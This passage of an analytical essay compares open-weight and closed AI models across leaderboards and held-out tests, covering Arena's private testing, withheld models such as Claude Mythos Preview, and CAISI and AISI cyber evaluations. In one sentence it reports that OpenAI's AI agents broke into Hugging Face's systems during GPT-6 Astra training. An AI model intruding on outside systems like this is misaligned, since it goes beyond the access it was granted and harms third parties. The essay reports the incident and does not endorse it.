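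Arena objected that the study understated the role of open models, which made up 40.9 percent by Arena's count. The study's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Some of the imbalance came from retiring models. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. About 88 percent of open-weight models and 80 percent of closed ones were no longer active. Retirement can also distort ratings. If users start asking more questions in Russian or about programming, a retired model that is good at these cannot improve its rating.

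To see whether Arena data would help a developer, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of training data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
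| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model won more than twice as often when trained on the most Arena data but did not improve on MMLU. Only 7.3 percent of the questions asked in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. If ArenaHard overlapped with the training data to a similar degree, exact copies can explain only a little of the model's gain. Most of it probably came from learning what kind of answer the judge preferred. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model's rating on the live site would rise as much. It still shows that Arena data can improve results on Arena-style questions without improving them on a test of knowledge.

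These advantages could distort the gap between closed and open-weight models in either direction. Closed models received most of the data, which could make the gap look too large. But Meta, the heaviest known user of private testing, did that testing before an open-weight release, which could make the gap look too small.

### What Arena has changed

LMArena revised its policy in May 2025. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

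New votes remove the winner's curse only gradually if the old votes still count. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest rating, which is about 13 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the old ones still make up three fifths of the total, and the rating is about 8 points too high. After 9,000 new votes, it is about 3 points too high.

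By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* had dropped the ten-version threshold. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it now marks the model's rating as preliminary until the model has enough new votes, though the policy does not give a number. The policy also addresses the problem with Llama 4. A developer that wants a rating published before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions will be identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

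Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Developers can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the result. But they can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any of those versions. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the scores of all private versions and to set a public limit on how many a developer can test, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither, so readers still can't tell whether a leading model was the only version its developer tested or the best of thirty.

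## Models that are never released or never scored

Developers can choose not to release a model, so the best closed model in an index may not be the best one that exists. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

### What an index leaves out

Artificial Analysis can't score a model it has no access to. Outside safety testers can examine unreleased models only if the developer volunteers access, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The ECI can use scores that developers publish, but it still requires scores on at least four benchmarks, which Epoch AI says keeps the index's values stable and fair. Epoch AI concentrates on models that may be at the frontier, so a leading publicly available model is unlikely to stay out of the index for long.

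Unreleased systems are more likely to be left out of the index. Epoch AI's May 2026 data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "Unreleased", with no ECI value. Some open-weight models also have no value, including Google's Gemma 4 31B, though a model that small was unlikely to lead its group. The minimum number of scores could also exclude a very strong model, because only scores between 10 and 90 percent count toward it. A model that scored 95 percent on ten tests and fell within that range on only three would not qualify.

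A restricted model can still get a score if its developer publishes enough results. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small number of partners could use. Epoch AI then gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and built a version of its cyber index that included the model. Anthropic also runs an internal version of Epoch AI's general index on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few scores link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so values from the two versions are not directly comparable.

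Leaving out the best closed model shrinks the measured gap in points but may not change the lag at first. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 150, the best closed model on sale scores 158 and a withheld closed model would score 163. The index shows a gap of 8 points, while the gap between existing models is 13. The lag is unaffected because it is measured from when a closed model first reached 150, probably months ago. The withheld model matters for the lag only once an open-weight model scores above 158. If the closed developer has released a model as good as the withheld one by then, the lag will be measured from that release rather than from when the withheld model was built, and will be understated.

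### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument that indices understate the closed lead has three premises.

1. Closed developers have stronger models than the ones they sell.
2. They hold models back for longer than open-weight developers do.
3. The gap that matters is between the models that exist, not between the models on sale.

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model on January 1 and puts it on sale on April 1. An open-weight developer finishes an equally good model on July 1 and publishes its weights on August 1. The public lag runs from April 1 to August 1, which is four months. The lag between existing models runs from January 1 to July 1, which is six months. In general,

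lag between existing models = public lag + closed holding time − open holding time.

In this example, the lag between existing models is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. If the open-weight developer had also held its model for three months, the public lag and the lag between existing models would both be four months. If it had held the model for five months, the lag between existing models would be two months, and the four-month public lag would overstate it.

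### Whether closed developers have stronger models than they sell

OpenAI has repeatedly announced results from models that nobody outside the company could use. In May 2026, one such model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which Willison (2026) discussed on August 1, presented ten more results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out on September 3. Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to that problem, found by an internal model "significantly more capable" than Astra. OpenAI had been training that model since August 28, so Astra may not have been the company's best model when it came out.

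These results show that stronger models existed, but not how far ahead they would have been on an index. OpenAI's system used about 130 billion output tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, with around 10,000 agents working at once in the successful group. No ordinary benchmark run gives a model that much computing power. The ten earlier results are harder to attribute to computing power, because the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost only about $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model.

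The Navier–Stokes model was also still in training when OpenAI announced the result. Developers, including open-weight developers, nearly always have a partly trained model that is better than their last release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the strongest unreleased models may be especially hard for outsiders to assess.

Developers of open-weight models also sometimes keep their better models closed. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026 only through its own service. It scored 149.1 on the ECI, slightly above Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 at 148.2. Qwen 3.6 Plus still appears in the index, but the best open-weight model's score can understate what developers of open-weight models are able to build.

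### Whether they hold them for longer

The table shows how long each model took to come out after its first known use or announcement. Most of these models probably existed before the date in the second column.

| Model | First known date | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | Announcement, December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 105 |
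| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Mathematical results, by August 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | At least 33 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | Notice of delay, June 10, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | 56 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Hosted access, July 16, 2026 | Weights, July 27, 2026 | 11 |

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of deliberate withholding. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24. On April 7 the company announced that it would limit the model to partners working on cyber defense, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it the first model since GPT-2 to be completely unavailable to the public at first (Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*).

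The public first got a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Fable 5 was one of two configurations of a new model, not Mythos Preview itself, so the 105 days are the delay for a level of capability rather than for a particular model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test on those subjects could therefore partly measure Opus 4.8, and a public score could understate the new model even after its release.

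The delay could greatly change a measured lag. On December 3, Raschka put Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind Fable 5. If Mythos Preview could already match Ergo's score when it was first used internally, counting from that date would raise the lag to 282 days. The time Amazon held Ergo before release would have to be subtracted from that figure, but the date of Ergo's first internal use is not public.

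GPT-6 Astra's delay was shorter and partly due to an accident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Some of this time went into changing the model, so not all of it should count as time when a finished product sat unused.

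Earlier delays were sometimes longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, but stresses that public evidence on internal use is limited. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. That count starts in November 2023 with Q*, an early form of the work that may have been much weaker than the released model. The longest delays may therefore include months of development.

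Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, because competition makes waiting costly. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year and that no model since has led for as long. A company that holds back its best model for several months now risks having a rival overtake it before the model earns anything.

Buck acknowledges that delays could grow again if one company pulled far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee thought a developer might never release its largest model and would instead sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. The large model would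 then have no release date, and a public index might never record it.

Open-weight developers appear to release faster, but the evidence is weak. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were downloadable on the day the models were announced, while Kimi K3's followed 11 days after its announcement and the largest GPT-2's after 264 days. A same-day release shows only that the developer didn't announce the model before releasing its weights, and the developer may have used the model internally for months.

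Such a delay may not appear in release records, as the gpt-oss case shows. OpenAI had planned to publish an open-weight model in June 2025 but announced on June 10 that it needed more time, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI delays the release of new open model until later this summer*. It published the weights 56 days later. Commey's comparison lists the delay as zero because OpenAI announced the finished model and published its weights on the same day.

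The delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights is easier to adjust for. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind closed models, measured to the date Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot had begun offering hosted access 11 days earlier, so the lag to first public use was 84 days.

Closed developers have probably held some recent models for one to four months before release. For open-weight developers, too few dates of first internal use are known to estimate an average holding time. The gap between all existing models, including unreleased ones, is wider than the public gap only if closed developers hold their models longer than open-weight developers do, which is plausible but unproven.

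### Bias or a different quantity

Models can have large effects before their general release. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find such flaws before the public could use a model of its class. A study of how AI affects security would be incomplete if it covered only generally released models.

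The public lag is still accurate for what it measures, but the dates in the example above give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the question.

| Question | Count from | Count to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long after a closed model goes on sale can a buyer download an equal? | Closed model on sale, April 1 | Weights published, August 1 | 4 months |
| How far apart are the developers? | Closed model finished, January 1 | Open-weight model finished, July 1 | 6 months |
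| How long after a capability first exists can anyone download it? | Closed model finished, January 1 | Weights published, August 1 | 7 months |

For a buyer, the public gap is the right one, because nobody can buy an unreleased model. The buyer still needs to check that a released model is available. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after introducing them in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes the shutdown to US export controls. While Fable 5 was unavailable, an index based only on release dates would have counted it among the closed models a buyer could use.

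A policymaker preparing for a dangerous capability to become downloadable needs the seven-month figure. It includes the month when the open-weight developer holds its model before release, because nobody can download the model during that time. Adding the four-month public lag to the date the closed model first existed would predict a download on May 1, three months too early, because the public lag starts when the closed model goes on sale.

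The forecast becomes less certain if a closed developer holds a model for an unusually long time. Suppose it waits a full year, until the following January 1. If open-weight developers make progress independently, their equivalent will still arrive on August 1, five months before the closed model is released. If they can catch up only by training on the closed model's outputs, a practice called distillation, their equivalent may not arrive until May 1, four months after the release. Buck thinks open-weight models have probably relied substantially on distillation, so withholding a model may delay its open-weight equivalent somewhat. Open-weight developers can also train on the outputs of rivals' released models, which would limit the delay.

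Commey points out that the lag between release dates differs from the time a given group needs to obtain a capability. A state or a well-funded criminal group might steal a model's weights or buy access through an intermediary before any open-weight equivalent exists. Other groups may be unable to run a model even after its release. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach of many small organizations.

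Epoch AI's public lag is also longer for cybersecurity than for models in general. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag on tests of a capability like this is a better basis for forecasting when it will become downloadable than the lag on a general index.

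## The gap between open-weight and closed models on public and held-out tests

If developers of open-weight models optimize more for public benchmarks than closed developers do, their models should trail closed models by more on held-out tests than on public ones. Several evaluators have found this pattern, but its cause is harder to establish because held-out tests also differ from public ones in ways other than being secret.

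### Seventeen benchmarks compared by threshold

The team that runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, published the broadest comparison in May 2026. It covered nine public and eight private benchmarks, with most scores from Epoch AI's collection. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

The team measured the lag as follows.

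1. On each benchmark, set a series of threshold scores, usually 5 percentage points apart.
2. For each threshold, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it.
3. Count the months between the two releases, and record the result under the open-weight model's release date.
4. Count each pair of models only once per benchmark, and discard a threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the result.
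5. Draw a smoothed trend through the roughly 110 remaining measurements, separately for public and private benchmarks.

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. For any threshold that these were the first closed and first open-weight models to cross, the gap was 4.3 months.

This definition measures the age of the gaps that a new open-weight model has just closed, not how long open-weight models will need to match today's best closed ones. It leaves out any threshold that no open-weight model has reached, however long ago a closed model passed it. On WeirdML, open-weight models had still not caught up with o1-preview 11 months after its release, and the analysis could include that gap only once one did. The team replies that past and present estimates are comparable because it leaves out unclosed gaps at every date. But if open-weight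 models have recently stalled on some private tests, the latest estimate is too low.

The method also gives longer lags than Epoch AI's or Raschka's whenever an open-weight model makes a big jump. Suppose closed models score 50, 55 and 62 percent on a test in January, March and June, and the best open-weight score rises from 45 to 61 percent in September. The thresholds at 50, 55 and 60 percent give gaps of eight, six and three months, or 5.7 on average. Raschka would count only the three months since a closed model first reached the new model's own level. Because of such a jump, the method measured a lag of around ten months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, although the team says the model was not that far behind the frontier. Jumps look bigger when few open-weight models have been evaluated on a test. One reader of the analysis noted that METR had last evaluated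 a Chinese model in November 2025.

The fourth step is meant to remove such cases, but it requires guesses about how untested models would have scored. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments. The team checked them and overruled some, always to keep a measurement Claude had rejected. The team published the reasons with the data, so others can repeat the analysis with stricter rules.

The winner's curse affects these measurements too. The team says that benchmarks typically test more closed models than open-weight ones, so the closed group has more chances to reach a given score early by luck, which lengthens the measured lag. The team did not estimate the size of the effect.

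Developers of closed models have also had access to some of the private benchmarks. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and companies whose closed models were tested on ARC-AGI received the questions through their own services. This exposure favors closed models, so it would make the lag of open-weight models on private tests look longer than it is.

The most serious difficulty is that the public and private benchmarks test different things. Seven of the nine public benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, consist of exam-style questions, and the other two test programming. The private ones include abstract puzzles, very hard mathematics, long stories, and METR's agent tasks. When the team grouped the benchmarks by subject, the lag was longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Researchers would have to compare public and private questions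 of the same kind to separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro shows the same contrast. In its technical report, DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with leading closed models on benchmarks it chose itself. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), those results put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

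CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It then fitted a one-parameter item response theory (IRT) model to the answers to individual questions. The table shows percentage scores, with benchmarks ordered by GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek |
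|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Held-out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 3 |
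| SMT 2025 | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 0 |

PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, asks a model to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 questions here are "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 34 and 33 points on these two tests, but by an average of only 4 points in the last six rows of the table. Anyone who saw only those eight rows might conclude that DeepSeek had trained for the public tests.

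The first row doesn't fit that explanation. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University, and CAISI later described it as public. Yet GPT-5.5's lead there is the largest of all, at 39 points, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the challenges. DeepSeek's report included none of the three tests with wide gaps, and all three leave the best models plenty of room to improve.

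Scores near the maximum compress the gaps on some of the other tests. On SMT 2025, a mathematics test, GPT-5.5 scores 99% and DeepSeek scores 96%, so their odds of a right answer are 99 to 1 and 24 to 1, a ratio of about four. On PortBench the ratio is about four and a half. By this measure, the 3-point lead on SMT is nearly as large as the 34-point lead on PortBench. The SMT ratio is much less certain, because 3 points on a 58-problem test is less than two problems.

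Ceilings can't explain the narrow gaps on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, because no model scored above 81 percent on either. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified may limit the scores of the strongest models. CAISI's version of FrontierScience, a set of science olympiad problems, hardly separates these models, and the small GPT-5.4 mini even scored higher than Opus 4.6.

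Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar overall ability, also helps test the contamination explanation. CAISI rates V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro leads by an average of 3 points on the last six tests in the table and by 3 points on PortBench. If DeepSeek had inflated its public scores much more than OpenAI had, V4 Pro's lead should have been larger on the public tests than on PortBench.

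The result is different for Claude Opus 4.6, rated 999. DeepSeek is ahead of Opus by an average of 0.7 points on the six public tests, but 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. Hill-climbing would produce this pattern, but DeepSeek is also 14 points behind Opus on the public hacking challenges. The smaller closed model may have had as much practice on popular benchmarks as DeepSeek did, or both may lack something Opus has that exam questions don't test.

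The weighting also affects the result. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, so it counts for a fifth of the total, as much as the three mathematics tests combined. The three tests with wide gaps make up half the total weight. GPT-5.5's average lead is 20 points with these weights and 14 points if all nine tests count equally. CAISI's fitted index doesn't use either figure directly, but the difference between them shows how much the choice of domains matters. Committing to a list of tests in advance prevents evaluators from choosing tests based on the results, but they still have to decide which abilities matter.

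The lag can also look short when DeepSeek doesn't choose the tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for which Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, and puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using an index with a different mix of tests was enough to reduce the estimated lag from eight months to about two.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

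CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 41.7 percent on PortBench, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by an average of 3 points on the same six public tests and by 36 points on PortBench.

Critics say that open-weight models' gains on public tests don't carry over to held-out ones, and the new scores raise the same concern about closed models. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test, rose from 79 to 87 percent, but its score on the held-out PortBench stayed at about 60. The newer PortBench score has a standard error of 4 points, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

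The table shows how far behind different evaluators put the two open-weight models. Britain's AISI used its own cybersecurity tests, which consist of short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's selection, as read by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
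| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |

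The six-month lag that CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 is shorter than the eight months it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but part of the difference may come from a change in the tests. CAISI used 16 benchmarks in May and 15 in July, when it no longer included ARC-AGI-2. Removing a test on which DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points could easily have shortened the measured lag.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap on ExploitBench, another public benchmark. The benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets in turning each into an attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by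 a wide margin*. The US models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Kimi K3 did better on the institutes' simulated network attack. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, so that rating is much less certain than the ratings of models scored on several tests.

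### Explanations for the difference

Hill-climbing on public benchmarks may help explain the gap, and it has become cheap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can raise a public score by building reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own composite of agent benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model was better.

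Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market that makes this kind of training affordable. A few leading US labs pay very high prices for new training tasks and datasets, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, later buy the same material at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese labs to keep up on any test that somebody can build a matching training environment for. Newer kinds of professional work, such as in law or accounting, may be harder for them because the data are more private than code.

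Lambert thinks that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed US labs do, because they want to appear close behind the leaders. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that this appearance helps them raise money and win users. But Lambert calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to attribute their success only to overfitting. Open-weight models are far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but Lambert says they do unexpectedly well on many other obscure tests. Developers are unlikely to have trained for all of those.

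Lambert attributes the remaining difference to closed models being more robust than open-weight models with similar scores. Lambert notices that open-weight models handle long inputs less well and that their agents need restarting more often. Closed developers also have more paying users with real problems, which gives them more varied training material. If this explanation is right, held-out tests measure a real difference in general skill that public tests miss because their questions are too uniform. Public indices would then understate the gap even if no model had been trained on benchmark questions.

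Hill-climbing and weaker general skill are hard to tell apart because both lead to low scores on unfamiliar tests. Programming results provide some evidence of a narrow focus. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models had fallen from 15 months to one or two on Artificial Analysis's coding index, but had grown moderately on most of the company's other measures. Yet on PortBench, which also tests programming, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were well behind Opus 4.6. Some of the improvement in coding scores was therefore probably specific to the tasks in common benchmarks.

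Degraded hosting could produce the same difference between public and private tests without any training on benchmarks. Owners of private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, which could keep them for training. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI therefore run open-weight models through third-party hosts that promise not to store data. Epoch AI's experiments showed that a bad host can halve a model's score. A subtler fault might lower a score by only a few points and go unnoticed. It would affect private tests most, because owners of public ones have no reason to avoid the developer's own service.

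CAISI's results limit how much of the gap hosting can explain. CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it controlled, using the developers' recommended settings. To check for errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond and Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. It still found wide gaps on PortBench. Reproducing scores on short exam questions doesn't rule out a fault that appears only in long agent tasks, but it makes a generally broken setup unlikely.

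An evaluation setup can favor one model even when it works correctly. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. GPT-5.5 led by about 1 point on those tests, so an evaluator using a standard prompt would have reported a gap several times as large. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

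CAISI gave every model the same token budget and the same simple agent software, which is fair in one sense but ignores differences in price. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a user could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help only with tasks the model can sometimes solve, but a comparison at equal cost could still show a smaller gap than one with equal token budgets.

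Another explanation is specific to cybersecurity. US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could account for the model's uneven results, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and Moonshot would therefore have received few answers to them. AISI and CAISI tested the US models with those filters off, so they measured skills that ordinary users could not have copied. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, since CAISI put it about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall. This doesn't refute the explanation for Kimi K3, because Z.ai may have relied on other training data.

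Critics of CAISI read its DeepSeek results less charitably, as a US agency finding US models best on tests that nobody else could run. One suggested that a Chinese evaluator might well reach the opposite conclusion. CAISI does have a declared interest. NIST, its parent agency, spoke of ensuring continued US leadership in AI when it announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek. A small error in how CAISI runs an agent test could also go uncorrected if it favored the models expected to win.

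The objection is strongest for PortBench, whose tasks outsiders can't inspect. It is weaker for the rest of the table, because the hacking challenges are public and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation that publishes its own scores. Those scores are about 6 points higher than CAISI's for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 because CAISI averages the tasks differently, so the gap between the two models hardly changes. The WeirdML team also found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests without using CAISI's results.

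### Whether the lag is growing

The WeirdML team found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on public and private benchmarks alike. Consistent with this, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 to be the best model from China at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

Other measurements show the gap narrowing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on the Intelligence Index peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI also measured a shorter lag in cybersecurity in 2026 than in 2025. The choice of starting point explains some of the disagreement. A trend that starts with DeepSeek V3 begins near a maximum, while one that starts with R1, released less than a month later, begins near a minimum.

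Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new one. In the era of reasoning models, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. These figures measure how long the first model of an era stays ahead, and newer closed models may be further ahead by the time it is matched. The result also depends on which model counts as first. GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, stayed ahead of open-weight models for 6 months.

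Dborin's forecast shows why it is risky to extend any of these lines. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and found that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. The post's title presents this as a prediction, but Dborin then repeated the analysis for 18 Artificial Analysis measures and found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. Dborin concluded that one could predict parity by Christmas or a constant five-month lag, depending on the measure.

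On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three months behind on the Progress Index by Raschka's count. Raschka's lags at release also don't decline steadily toward zero. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November 2026.

The forecast came closer on the Intelligence Index, the index Dborin made it for. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when Moonshot began offering it through its own service on October 23, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Six weeks later, the best closed models led by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The forecast would have looked almost right in late October, but it was clearly wrong by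 early December.

### Figures without their definitions

EconoTimes also changed the meaning of Raschka's 93-day lag when it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached a US model's level "within 93 days", which sounds like the time Moonshot needed to catch up. The lag includes 29 days after Kimi's weights came out, so Moonshot had needed at most 64 days, or 52 counting to the start of its hosted service. EconoTimes took the figure as a sign that the gap was narrowing, but a lag measured on a single day can't show whether the gap is narrowing or widening.

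A small percentage gap and a lag of several months can both be correct. In CAISI's own table, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 4 points on six public tests, and the same evaluation gives a lag of eight months. The website Live in the Future contrasted that lag with a gap of 2.7 percent between US and Chinese models on public benchmarks, as if the first figure disproved the second.

CAISI's charts and the 2.7 percent figure both compare US with Chinese models, so neither strictly measures the gap between open-weight and closed models. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Amazon's open-weight Ergo was nearly twice as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference that readers would miss if they treated "open-weight" and "Chinese" as the same group.

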